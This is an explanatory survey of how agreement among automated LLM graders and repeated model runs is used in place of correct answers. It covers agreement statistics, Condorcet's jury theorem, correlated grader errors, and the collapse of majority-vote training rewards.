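# Using agreement among automated graders in place of correct answers

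## What graders' agreement is used for, and when it should work

Developers of AI systems often have to grade outputs that no test can check, such as a legal analysis, a summary or a piece of medical advice. Experts are slow and expensive, so since about 2023 evaluators have increasingly used language models as graders, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". A single model can make mistakes that other models would not, so many evaluators ask several models and check whether they agree. When there is no correct answer to compare with, evaluators use this agreement instead. How well this works depends on why the models agree.

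Automated graders can agree on a mark when trained examiners disagree widely, as happened with an essay from a mock Thai bar examination in early 2026. The candidate reached the right conclusion on a question about company directors' authority, but argued from a general rule in the Civil and Commercial Code and never named the good-faith exception that decided the point. Three language models gave the essay 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5 out of ten. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council, using the same question, official answer and grading regulation, gave it 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) traces the examiners' split to a gap in the regulation. A correct conclusion earns at most 1 point if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", but the regulation does not specify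 which term applies to an answer that omits a decisive section. Someone who saw only the models' marks would have thought 5.5 was a safe mark for the essay, although no examiner gave it anything between 1 and 7.

A grader is a language model that does this work (many papers say "judge"), and a panel is a group of graders whose verdicts on the same item an evaluator combines. The reference is the label or score that evaluators compare an output or a grader against. An output is unverifiable if no test, proof, measurement or settled answer is available when someone has to grade it. The Thai essay is partly unverifiable, because a grader can check its conclusion against the official answer but has no way to verify the quality of its reasoning.

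### Three uses of agreement

In the simplest use of agreement, the evaluator treats the graders' majority verdict or average score as the correct label for an output. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for restoring safe behaviour in modified open-weight models, bases all its headline results on the majority verdict of three model graders. All three gave the same label on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses. Three graders choosing between two labels by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time, or less often if they had more labels to choose from.

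A label can be wrong even when graders agree closely on it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed so closely that using the median instead made no clear difference. Comparison with 300 scores from expert panels showed that the models were consistently stricter than the experts, which the models' agreement with one another could not have revealed.

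Systems also use agreement as a confidence score, a measure of how far to trust an answer. An output that nine in ten graders accept gets more trust than one that six in ten accept. The score can also come from how consistently one model answers the same question over many attempts. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists systems that use such scores to choose between keeping a cheap model's answer and passing the question to a more expensive one, to draw more samples when the first few conflict, or to decline to answer. Engineers who build these systems assume that consistency indicates correctness.

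Finally, agreement can work as a filter. Outputs on which every grader agrees go through, and a person reviews the rest. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies a strict version of this rule for database queries, in which a committee of models accepts a query only if every member does. The researchers could check the accepted queries by running them.

These uses require different things from a panel. Labels have to be right often enough, and their errors must not favour one of the systems being compared. A confidence score can be useful even when many answers are wrong, as long as higher agreement goes with higher accuracy. A filter has the strictest requirements because nobody rechecks what it passes, so an error that all the graders share goes undetected. A panel may therefore be good enough to rank two chatbots but not to act as a filter.

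### Measuring agreement, and what the measures leave out

The plain percentage of items on which two graders agree is misleading when one label is common. Two graders who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes this luck. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate that the graders' label frequencies would produce by chance, then

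κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders had agreed on 90% of outputs, kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

Correcting for chance agreement can produce odd-looking results. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three senior law students read a model's analyses of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights and record whether each of four legal steps was present. All three agreed on 229 of 240 judgments, and pairs of students agreed 97% of the time on average, yet kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.14. Nearly every analysis contained every step, so chance alone would have produced agreement of a little over 96%. A low kappa may therefore result from careless raters or from a sample in which nearly every item calls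 for the same answer.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same principle and equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and on a five-point scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. It is negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance. The Thai examiners' alpha was −0.34 on five essays answering the disputed question and 0.75 on ten essays answering two other questions. Alpha also varies with the task. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three graders from different companies had an alpha of 0.68 when judging the factual correctness of answers to questions and 0.55 when judging that of summaries.

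For sets of labels, such as the diagnosis codes a coder attaches to a clinical note, researchers often measure agreement with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in either. Two coders who assign three codes each and have two in common score 2/4, or 0.5, with no correction for agreement that could occur by chance.

These formulas don't include a correct answer. Between two graders, they measure reliability, which is whether the graders give the same verdict, rather than validity, which is whether the verdict is right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* reports figures on both. When three models scored how thoroughly each legal step was carried out, alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the law students. However, each model's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. This is weaker evidence against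 the models than it looks, because the students' marks clustered at the top of the scale, and any grader would struggle to correlate with marks that barely vary. Still, the models' higher alpha does not make up for their low correlation with the students.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a more telling experiment, which tried to raise agreement on purpose. Han and Kim found the clauses of a grading rubric on which five graders most often split, and had one of the five rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, alpha rose by 0.069. Editing the same number of other clauses did little, so the gain came from choosing the contested ones. Agreement with expert ratings, however, did not detectably change (the change in rank correlation was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the rewriting failed to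 raise agreement among the graders by the margin Han and Kim had set in advance, so the result comes from one dataset out of three.

### Condorcet's theorem and the independence it needs

Agreement does not directly measure truth. The usual argument for trusting it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group choosing by majority between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

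Adding two voters shows why a larger group can be more accurate. They can change the group's decision only if it was won by one vote and they both vote against it. If each voter is independently right with probability p, then when one vote decides the result, the newcomers correct a wrong decision with probability (1 − p) × p² and overturn a right one with probability p × (1 − p)². The correction is more likely whenever p is above one half. For a single grader who is right 80% of the time, adding two more of the same kind gains 12.8 percentage points and loses 3.2, which brings the majority's accuracy to 89.6%.

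Unanimity among these three graders is much stronger evidence than a bare majority. All three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³), so they are unanimous on 52% of items and right on 98.5% of those. On the other 48%, the vote splits two to one. Two opposing votes cancel out, so the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single grader.

All of this depends on the graders being conditionally independent, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one grader's verdict gives no information about another's. For example, if you already know that an essay's conclusion is wrong, learning that one grader accepted it should not make you think the next grader is more likely to accept it. Competent graders who meet this condition will still agree more often than chance, because each of them tends towards the right answer.

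Keeping the graders apart does not make their verdicts independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the belief that it does a tempting mistake. Jurors who vote in secret cannot influence one another's votes, but they have heard the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead them all. Similarly, graders that never see each other's verdicts still read the same output under the same rubric, and models from different developers may share tendencies from their training.

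Suppose something of this kind leads all three graders to the same verdict on half the items, and that verdict is right 80% of the time. On the other half, they still judge independently. Each grader is as accurate as before.

| | Independent on every item | One shared verdict on half the items |
|---|---|---|
| Each grader is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| All three agree | 52% | 76% |
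| Right when all three agree | 98.5% | 86.3% |
| Unanimous and wrong, per 1,000 items | 8 | 104 |
| Kappa between two graders (both answers equally common) | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The dependent panel agrees more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence that a grade is correct. An evaluator using it as a filter would send 24% of the items to a person instead of 48%, but would let through thirteen times as many errors. Kappa does not reveal the problem. It nearly doubles here, and it corrects for how often graders use each label but not for the mistakes they share. Real panels show heavy dependence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models carried the information of about two independent votes, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found about the same figure for 32 models.

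Graders' judgments may well be independent once more than the true answer is held fixed, for example among essays that are all fluent, confident and wrong in one particular way. But graders may be right less than half the time on such essays, and Condorcet's theorem then implies that majority voting lowers accuracy. If three independent graders are each right on 40% of these essays, their majority is right on 35.2%, and a bigger panel does worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a basic tension in jury theorems, since the facts one must fix to make independence believable include the facts that make some cases misleading. More modest versions of the theorem avoid the problem by assuming only that voters are competent more often than not, but they no longer imply that a huge group cannot err.

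Condorcet's theorem also requires that some fact make the verdict correct. This condition is easy to overlook in his courtroom setting, where the defendant either did or did not commit the crime. But it is doubtful that any fact fixes the Thai essay's mark at 1 or at 7 as long as the regulation doesn't cover the case. If none does, the theorem doesn't apply to a panel that settles on 5.5.

### The first model panels, and testing only where answers exist

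Panels of models became popular through work at the AI company Cohere. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with a single large grader, GPT-4, then the usual choice. They were worried about cost and about models favouring their own outputs. They treated human judgments as correct on all six datasets. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human annotators was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer than GPT-4's to the ranking by human voters on the Chatbot Arena website, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much to run.

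The result is solid as a comparison between a panel and one large model under a given prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on the first question set from 0.627 to 0.725, so part of the gap between it and the panel came from the instructions. On the third set, Haiku alone scored 0.873, slightly higher than the panel it belonged to. A more important limitation for unverifiable outputs is that the graders in the question-answering tests were given the correct answer. They had to decide whether a response contained it, a task Verga and colleagues liken to fuzzy string matching. Three models that do this well may do much worse when they have to work out the correct answer themselves.

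That limitation is hard to avoid, because researchers can test whether agreement signals correctness only where the answers are known, and evaluators then rely on agreement where they are not. Suppose an evaluator without answers sees three graders agree on 76% of items. They could be the dependent panel in the table, whose unanimous verdicts are right 86.3% of the time. They could also be three fully independent graders who are each right about 91% of the time, and whose unanimous verdicts are right 99.9% of the time. If both answers are equally common, the two panels produce exactly the same pattern of votes, so collecting more votes of the same kind will never tell them apart. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about reliability coefficients in general, that learning how often a grader errs, and in which direction, requires labels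 known to be right.

Evaluators can borrow such labels from other items, and usually do. They then have to assume that the items with answers are like the items without them. There is reason to doubt this, because the items with answers are often the ones that people found easy to settle. In the Thai study, three leading models and the three examiners were equally consistent on the ten essays where the regulation determined the mark, so a test on those essays would have shown no problem with the models. On the disputed question, 22 of the 26 models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tried scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Fifteen essays and one strict examiner are a small sample, but any evaluator who picks graders for their agreement with the majority of experts will discard models that read the rule the way the minority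 does.

Even where labels exist, they can be a poor way to choose a grader. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined the standard procedure, which is to collect several human ratings per item, reduce them to one "gold" label and choose the grader that matches it most often. Many items have more than one reasonable rating, and forcing raters to pick one hides this. In a test on toxic comments with five commercial models, the grader chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several acceptable ratings. Matching the labels may also take less understanding than it seems. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that graders blind to the quality being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

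How well a grader agrees with human labels can also depend heavily on who provided them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups of people who had read the same texts. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Both groups' combined ratings were reliable, so noise in the human scores does not explain the difference. An evaluator who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would probably have rejected the grader.

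## Repeated runs of one model on exam questions and a clinical benchmark

The cheapest panel is one model asked the same question many times. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the answers vary from run to run. Evaluators often keep the most frequent answer and use its share of the runs as a confidence score. This share is called self-consistency or self-agreement. Repeated runs are also the least independent kind of panel, because every run has the same training and the same gaps in its knowledge.

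On any single question, however, the runs are independent draws, and Condorcet's theorem applies with p as the model's chance of getting that question right. If the model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 51 runs is right about 93% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 7% of the time. More runs make the majority more likely to match the answer the model gives most often. This reduces the effect of chance, but if the model has learned a formula wrongly, it will get the formula wrong in most runs, and the majority answer will be wrong too.

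### Fifty answers to every exam question

Ding tested self-agreement on questions with known answers. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course each collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which includes the small nano, the mid-sized mini and the full GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant compared nano with mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini with GPT-4.1. An average of 2.5 people put each question to each model using their own prompts, so Ding could check whether an error recurred under someone else's wording. Although the models were answering questions rather than grading, a grader without a reference answer has to do much the same work.

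In the 265,000 answers, a model's agreement with itself gave some information about correctness, but not much. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between self-agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 (GPT-4.1, the largest model, on GPQA) to 0.59 (mini on AIME).

| GPQA Diamond | Mean agreement | Majority right | Entries with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those entries | Rank correlation |
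|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

(An entry is one person's 50 answers to one question. The second row comes from the comparison with GPT-4.1.)

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of entries. Its majority answer was right on 52% of those entries, only slightly more than the 48% it got right overall. For mini reasoning step by step, the majority answer was right on 72% of high-agreement entries, compared with 58% overall. Agreement does little to distinguish a model's good answers from its bad ones when the model agrees with itself on nearly everything.

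GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind current models, so these error rates are a poor guide to how a grader chosen today would perform. The more durable finding is that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Ding suggests that training after the initial language-modelling stage may make a model give the same answer more often, but did not test this. The participants had not recorded which model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1 and mini were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent (0.89 against 0.82). The sample was too small to confirm that agreement among GPT-4.1's runs was also a worse guide to correctness than agreement among mini's.

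Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to measure how much of the agreement on wrong answers is explained by a fixed tendency towards one wrong answer. For each set of 50 answers with a wrong majority, they counted how often each wrong answer appeared in other people's runs of the same question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Allowing the tendency to differ between runs more than accounted for the remainder on AIME. On five open-weight models, which they sampled under one fixed procedure, the simulation with a fixed tendency reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Wrong consensus of this kind looks like 50 independent draws from one skewed distribution, so drawing another 50 answers would give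 much the same result.

Many of the errors persisted across different people and prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who asked got a confidently wrong answer, although a few of these questions may have faulty answer keys. Changing the order of the options had more effect. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the majority answer had the same content under every ordering only 35% of the time for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Some of the agreement was therefore on an option's letter rather than its content, which rerunning an identical prompt could not have shown.

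Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation, stopping once a consensus had formed took an average of 19.8 answers per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. This works as long as early votes predict the remaining ones, which they do well even when they are wrong. Agreement was less useful for choosing a model. A system that kept high-agreement answers from a cheap model and sent the other questions to the more expensive GPT-4.1 answered at most 36% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 40% for mini alone, because GPT-4.1 was no better at the hard questions. Other confidence signals were not clearly better than agreement. On 50 questions, mini's self-agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence.

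Ding also drew ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions from three of Anthropic's models, which reason internally before they answer. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, and its rank correlation was 0.74, against 0.44 for Opus. Sonnet's lead in overall accuracy (63% against 58%) amounts to two or three questions, so this check supports the GPT-4.1 result only weakly. A panel of models from different companies can also make the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Anthropic models, both failed 15 of the questions they had in common and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as their general biases towards particular letters would produce.

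### Five runs with a rulebook: the MedCalc-Bench audit

Repeated runs of one model gave better results in an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models read a patient's notes and compute a medical score, such as a measure of stroke risk. To produce the reference labels, GPT-4 had extracted clinical values and scripts had computed scores from them. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) first gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, each of the 1,047 test labels, together with the patient's notes and a record of how the label had been derived. They ran the model five times per label and counted a label as a likely error only if at least four runs flagged it. That happened for 279 labels (26.6%).

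In the next stage, Gemini received only the notes and the question, and had to compute the score itself. It could search for the official scoring rule, run code to do the arithmetic, and reply that the notes lacked the necessary information. The five runs reached the required agreement (normally four out of five) on 887 cases. On 286 of these, or 27.3% of the whole test set, the runs agreed either on a score that differed from the original label by more than 5% or that no score could be computed. Ye and colleagues find it reassuring that 27.3% is close to 26.6%, but this is fairly weak support because the same model produced both figures and could have misread the same rule in both stages.

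The stronger evidence comes from three physicians who recomputed 50 of the scores, in most cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the recomputed labels on 37 cases (74%; 95% interval 60% to 84%) and the original labels on 10 (20%; 95% interval 11% to 33%). Ye and colleagues drew these cases from a list ranked by how far the two labels disagreed, restricted to scores within the physicians' specialties, so neither percentage estimates accuracy on the whole benchmark. Two labels that are far apart can rarely both be right, so the comparison mainly shows which one to trust when they conflict. It doesn't test cases where the labels agree, and GPT-4 and Gemini may have made the same mistake in those.

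Even with tools, the consensus was often wrong on these difficult cases. In 13 of the 50, the physician rejected the answer that Gemini's runs had agreed on. Only one physician checked each case, so some of the 13 rejections may be mistakes or judgments on which doctors would disagree.

The tools and notes gave Gemini an outside source to check against, which the models in Ding's experiment lacked. The original errors included a physiologically impossible value that GPT-4 may have extracted by confusing haemoglobin with albumin, a script that counted one component of a coma score twice, and a correction for high blood sugar applied to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Checking the notes or the published rule exposes each of these errors, whereas a model working from memory may repeat its mistake in all five runs. Once the model has the right rule, voting can remove the occasional misreading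 or arithmetic slip. Ye and colleagues evaluated the whole procedure at once, so their results don't show how much the tools and the vote each contributed. They acknowledge that voting would not remove a consistent misinterpretation of a scoring rule. Where the physicians' answers exposed one, the researchers corrected the labels of other cases that used the same rule, so one expert judgment could fix many labels.

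Training on the recomputed labels also produced a more accurate model. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The copies differed only in which labels decided the reward. On the 50 physician-checked cases, the copy trained on recomputed labels reached 51.9% accuracy and the other reached 38.4%. This difference exaggerates the benefit, since Ye and colleagues chose those cases because the two sets of labels differed on them. On related medical tests, the advantage was about one point.

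### Majority agreement as a training reward

Gemini's labels stayed fixed while Qwen learned from them. In a cheaper method, the model produces its own labels by voting, so the labels can change as it trains. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem 64 times, treated the most frequent answer as correct, and rewarded every answer that matched it. They trained on the test questions without using the answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On GPQA, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

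The gain on AIME is surprising because the majority answer was initially right on only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues explain it by what they call a "lucky hit". If the true answer is 7 and the vote wrongly settles on 9, a run that answers 5 still correctly gets no reward. The model's wrong answers varied so much that 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. On a test with four options, wrong answers are more likely to coincide, which may be part of the reason GPQA did not improve.

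That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds because, whenever the vote is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, however many zeros are correct. The training algorithm also gives each rewarded answer more weight when fewer runs earn the reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a fraction f of the runs earns the reward, the push towards each rewarded answer is proportional to √((1 − f)/f). This equals 0.5 when 80% of runs agree and about 2.2 when only a sixth do, so the push per rewarded answer is more than four times as large with the weaker agreement.

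Yan and colleagues withhold the reward unless the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and a clear margin, and they penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain. With 32 runs per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on AIME 2025 under this scheme and 16.8% under the plain majority reward. With 64 runs, the gap shrank to 3.8 points.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a more serious problem with longer training. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself improves at first, then collapses and gives the same final answer to every question. It still earns the full reward because all its runs agree. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, observed the same rise and fall when they trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the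 correct one. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key would have thought the model was still improving. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed at around 1,000 training steps.

He and colleagues explain why voting entrenches whatever the model already tends to answer. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If an update went all the way to its optimum, the odds of the majority answer would change as follows:

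new odds = old odds × e^(1/β).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. As long as the majority answer does not change, p approaches 1 whether or not that answer is right, because the formula has no term for correctness. In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of majority agreement. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency, right or wrong.

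A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during majority-vote training of three small models. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch and got worse at 21.6%. The average score of the weakest model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, rose from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500 while it got worse at 53.8% of the problems, because the gains came from problems it could already solve some or all of the time. On the problems it ended up failing, the correct answer initially won the vote about 58% of the time, but almost never did by the final third of training. Stronger models got worse at fewer problems. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of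 MATH-500, got worse at 0.8%.

A higher test score also doesn't prove that the majority votes were right. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all of its initial majority answers were wrong. The model kept giving those wrong answers but still improved on two other mathematics tests. Part of the early gain from rewarding majority answers may come from learning the expected answer format, an explanation He and colleagues cite from earlier work.

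In He and colleagues' experiments, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* offers a likely reason. With 30 problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each, so every run earns the same reward and there is nothing left to learn from. With a large set, there are always some problems on which the runs disagree, and the model can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise traces collapse to the way an update on one problem changes the answers to others.

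Developers can delay or avoid the collapse by training on easier problems or by stopping early, which requires a small set of labelled problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also found that computing the majority labels once, from the original model, kept training stable and worked about as well as updating them. However, keeping training stable does not correct wrong labels. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves a similar limit for methods that keep a model's answers varied. If these methods treat all answers alike, they can keep the correct answer among the samples but cannot make it more common than a wrong majority answer.

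Correcting a wrong majority requires information from outside the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check with external tools before the vote becomes a reward, much as Ye and colleagues gave Gemini a search engine and a calculator. A model can sometimes do the checking itself if checking is much easier than solving. In a test by He and colleagues, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and solutions were rewarded if the model judged them correct when checking them. Accuracy kept improving without the usual collapse, but the smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

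## A panel of nine models worth about two independent votes

Other models may provide information that repeated runs of one model lack. Kohli tested how much they add, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B.

The task was language inference. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a grader reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the grader picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. All the items come from ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The sample was 1,000 items per dataset, split equally among items with low, moderate and high disagreement between people.

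### How nine votes become two

Score a grader 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every item it gets right. If all graders err equally often, their scores have the same variance, v. The average score of k independent graders has variance v/k, so chance matters less as the panel grows. If the errors of a typical pair of graders have correlation r, the variance of the average is instead

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r),

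because each grader's errors now vary together with those of the k − 1 others. A panel of n independent graders would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The mean correlation on MNLI was 0.391, so the nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Subsets of five were worth 1.96 votes on average. Adding more graders with the same mean correlation could not raise the panel's worth above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

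Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy too.

Kohli recommends caution whenever the effective number of votes is less than half the number of graders. Large panels are more likely to fall below that threshold. With a correlation of 0.391, three graders are worth 1.68 votes, which is above their threshold of 1.5. Four graders provide more information, at 1.84 votes, but fall below their threshold of 2.

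### The gap to an independent panel

The effective number describes variance, but an evaluator usually wants to know about accuracy. Kohli therefore simulated a panel with the same graders but independent errors. For each grader, Kohli counted how often it gave each label when the correct one was "implies", "contradicts" or "neither", separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulation then drew each grader's vote independently at random from those frequencies and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item.

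On MNLI, the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time and the real majority 72.0%. Kohli repeated the analysis on the other two datasets and on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two responses and the right choice is known.

| Nine graders | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
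| Simulated independent majority right | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual majority right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single grader right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The effective number of votes measures how much the members of a panel add to one another, not how accurate the panel is. The panel has its fewest effective votes on RewardBench, where its accuracy is highest.

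The nine graders tended to make errors on the same MNLI items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent graders of this quality would be wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. An evaluator who accepted only unanimous verdicts would have sent 681 of the 1,000 items to a person and still accepted 29 wrong labels.

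*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) explains this pattern with a simple model in which each item has its own probability of being graded correctly. That probability follows a beta distribution across items, with parameters p(1/r − 1) and (1 − p)(1/r − 1), where p is the graders' average accuracy and r is the correlation between their errors on the same item. For panels made of repeated runs of one grader, the beta model's predictions were typically off by 0.8 percentage points on one dataset and 0.4 on another, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8 and 9.3 points.

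Kohli's nine graders were right 67.5% of the time on average. With that figure and r = 0.391, the beta model predicts that all nine will be right on 288 items (actual: 290), all nine will be wrong on 47 (51), and a majority will be right on 70.9% (72.0%). The model also implies that a typical grader is more likely to be wrong than right on over a quarter of the items. Adding graders makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those items, which cancels most of the accuracy gained on the others.

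### Are the shared errors really errors?

An item's "correct" label may be one that barely half the annotators chose, or fewer. If all nine models pick the second most popular label, that counts as nine correlated errors, even if their reading is reasonable. This happened on some items. Of the 51 MNLI items that every grader got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which annotators disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the annotators, and the panel's "wrong" answers had the support of 35% of annotators on average.

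Ambiguity does not explain most of the dependence, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. RewardBench, which has known answers, gave the lowest figure. Kohli also shuffled each grader's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which keeps the effect of ambiguity and removes any other link between graders. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. This test can't rule out that some items are hard for models in ways that people do not notice, but errors shared for that reason would also make agreement unreliable for an evaluator.

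For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels at random from each item's 100 and computed their effective number in the same way. It came to 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The draws for any given item are independent, so the effective number falls short of ten only because some items divide people more than others. By the same calculation, nine draws on MNLI would be worth about 5.5 votes. That is a fairer target for the nine models than nine votes, and they reached well under half of it. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their own majority defines the right answer.

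Li and colleagues compared how the votes of 32 models split on each item with how the 100 human labels split, so they didn't need a single correct label. A random sample of people also reproduces the full human split imperfectly, with an expected squared error inversely proportional to the sample's size. The panel's error can therefore be converted into the number of people whose expected error would be the same, which was 2.3 on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Crediting minority readings helps the panel on two of the datasets, but Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would reproduce the human split no better than four people would.

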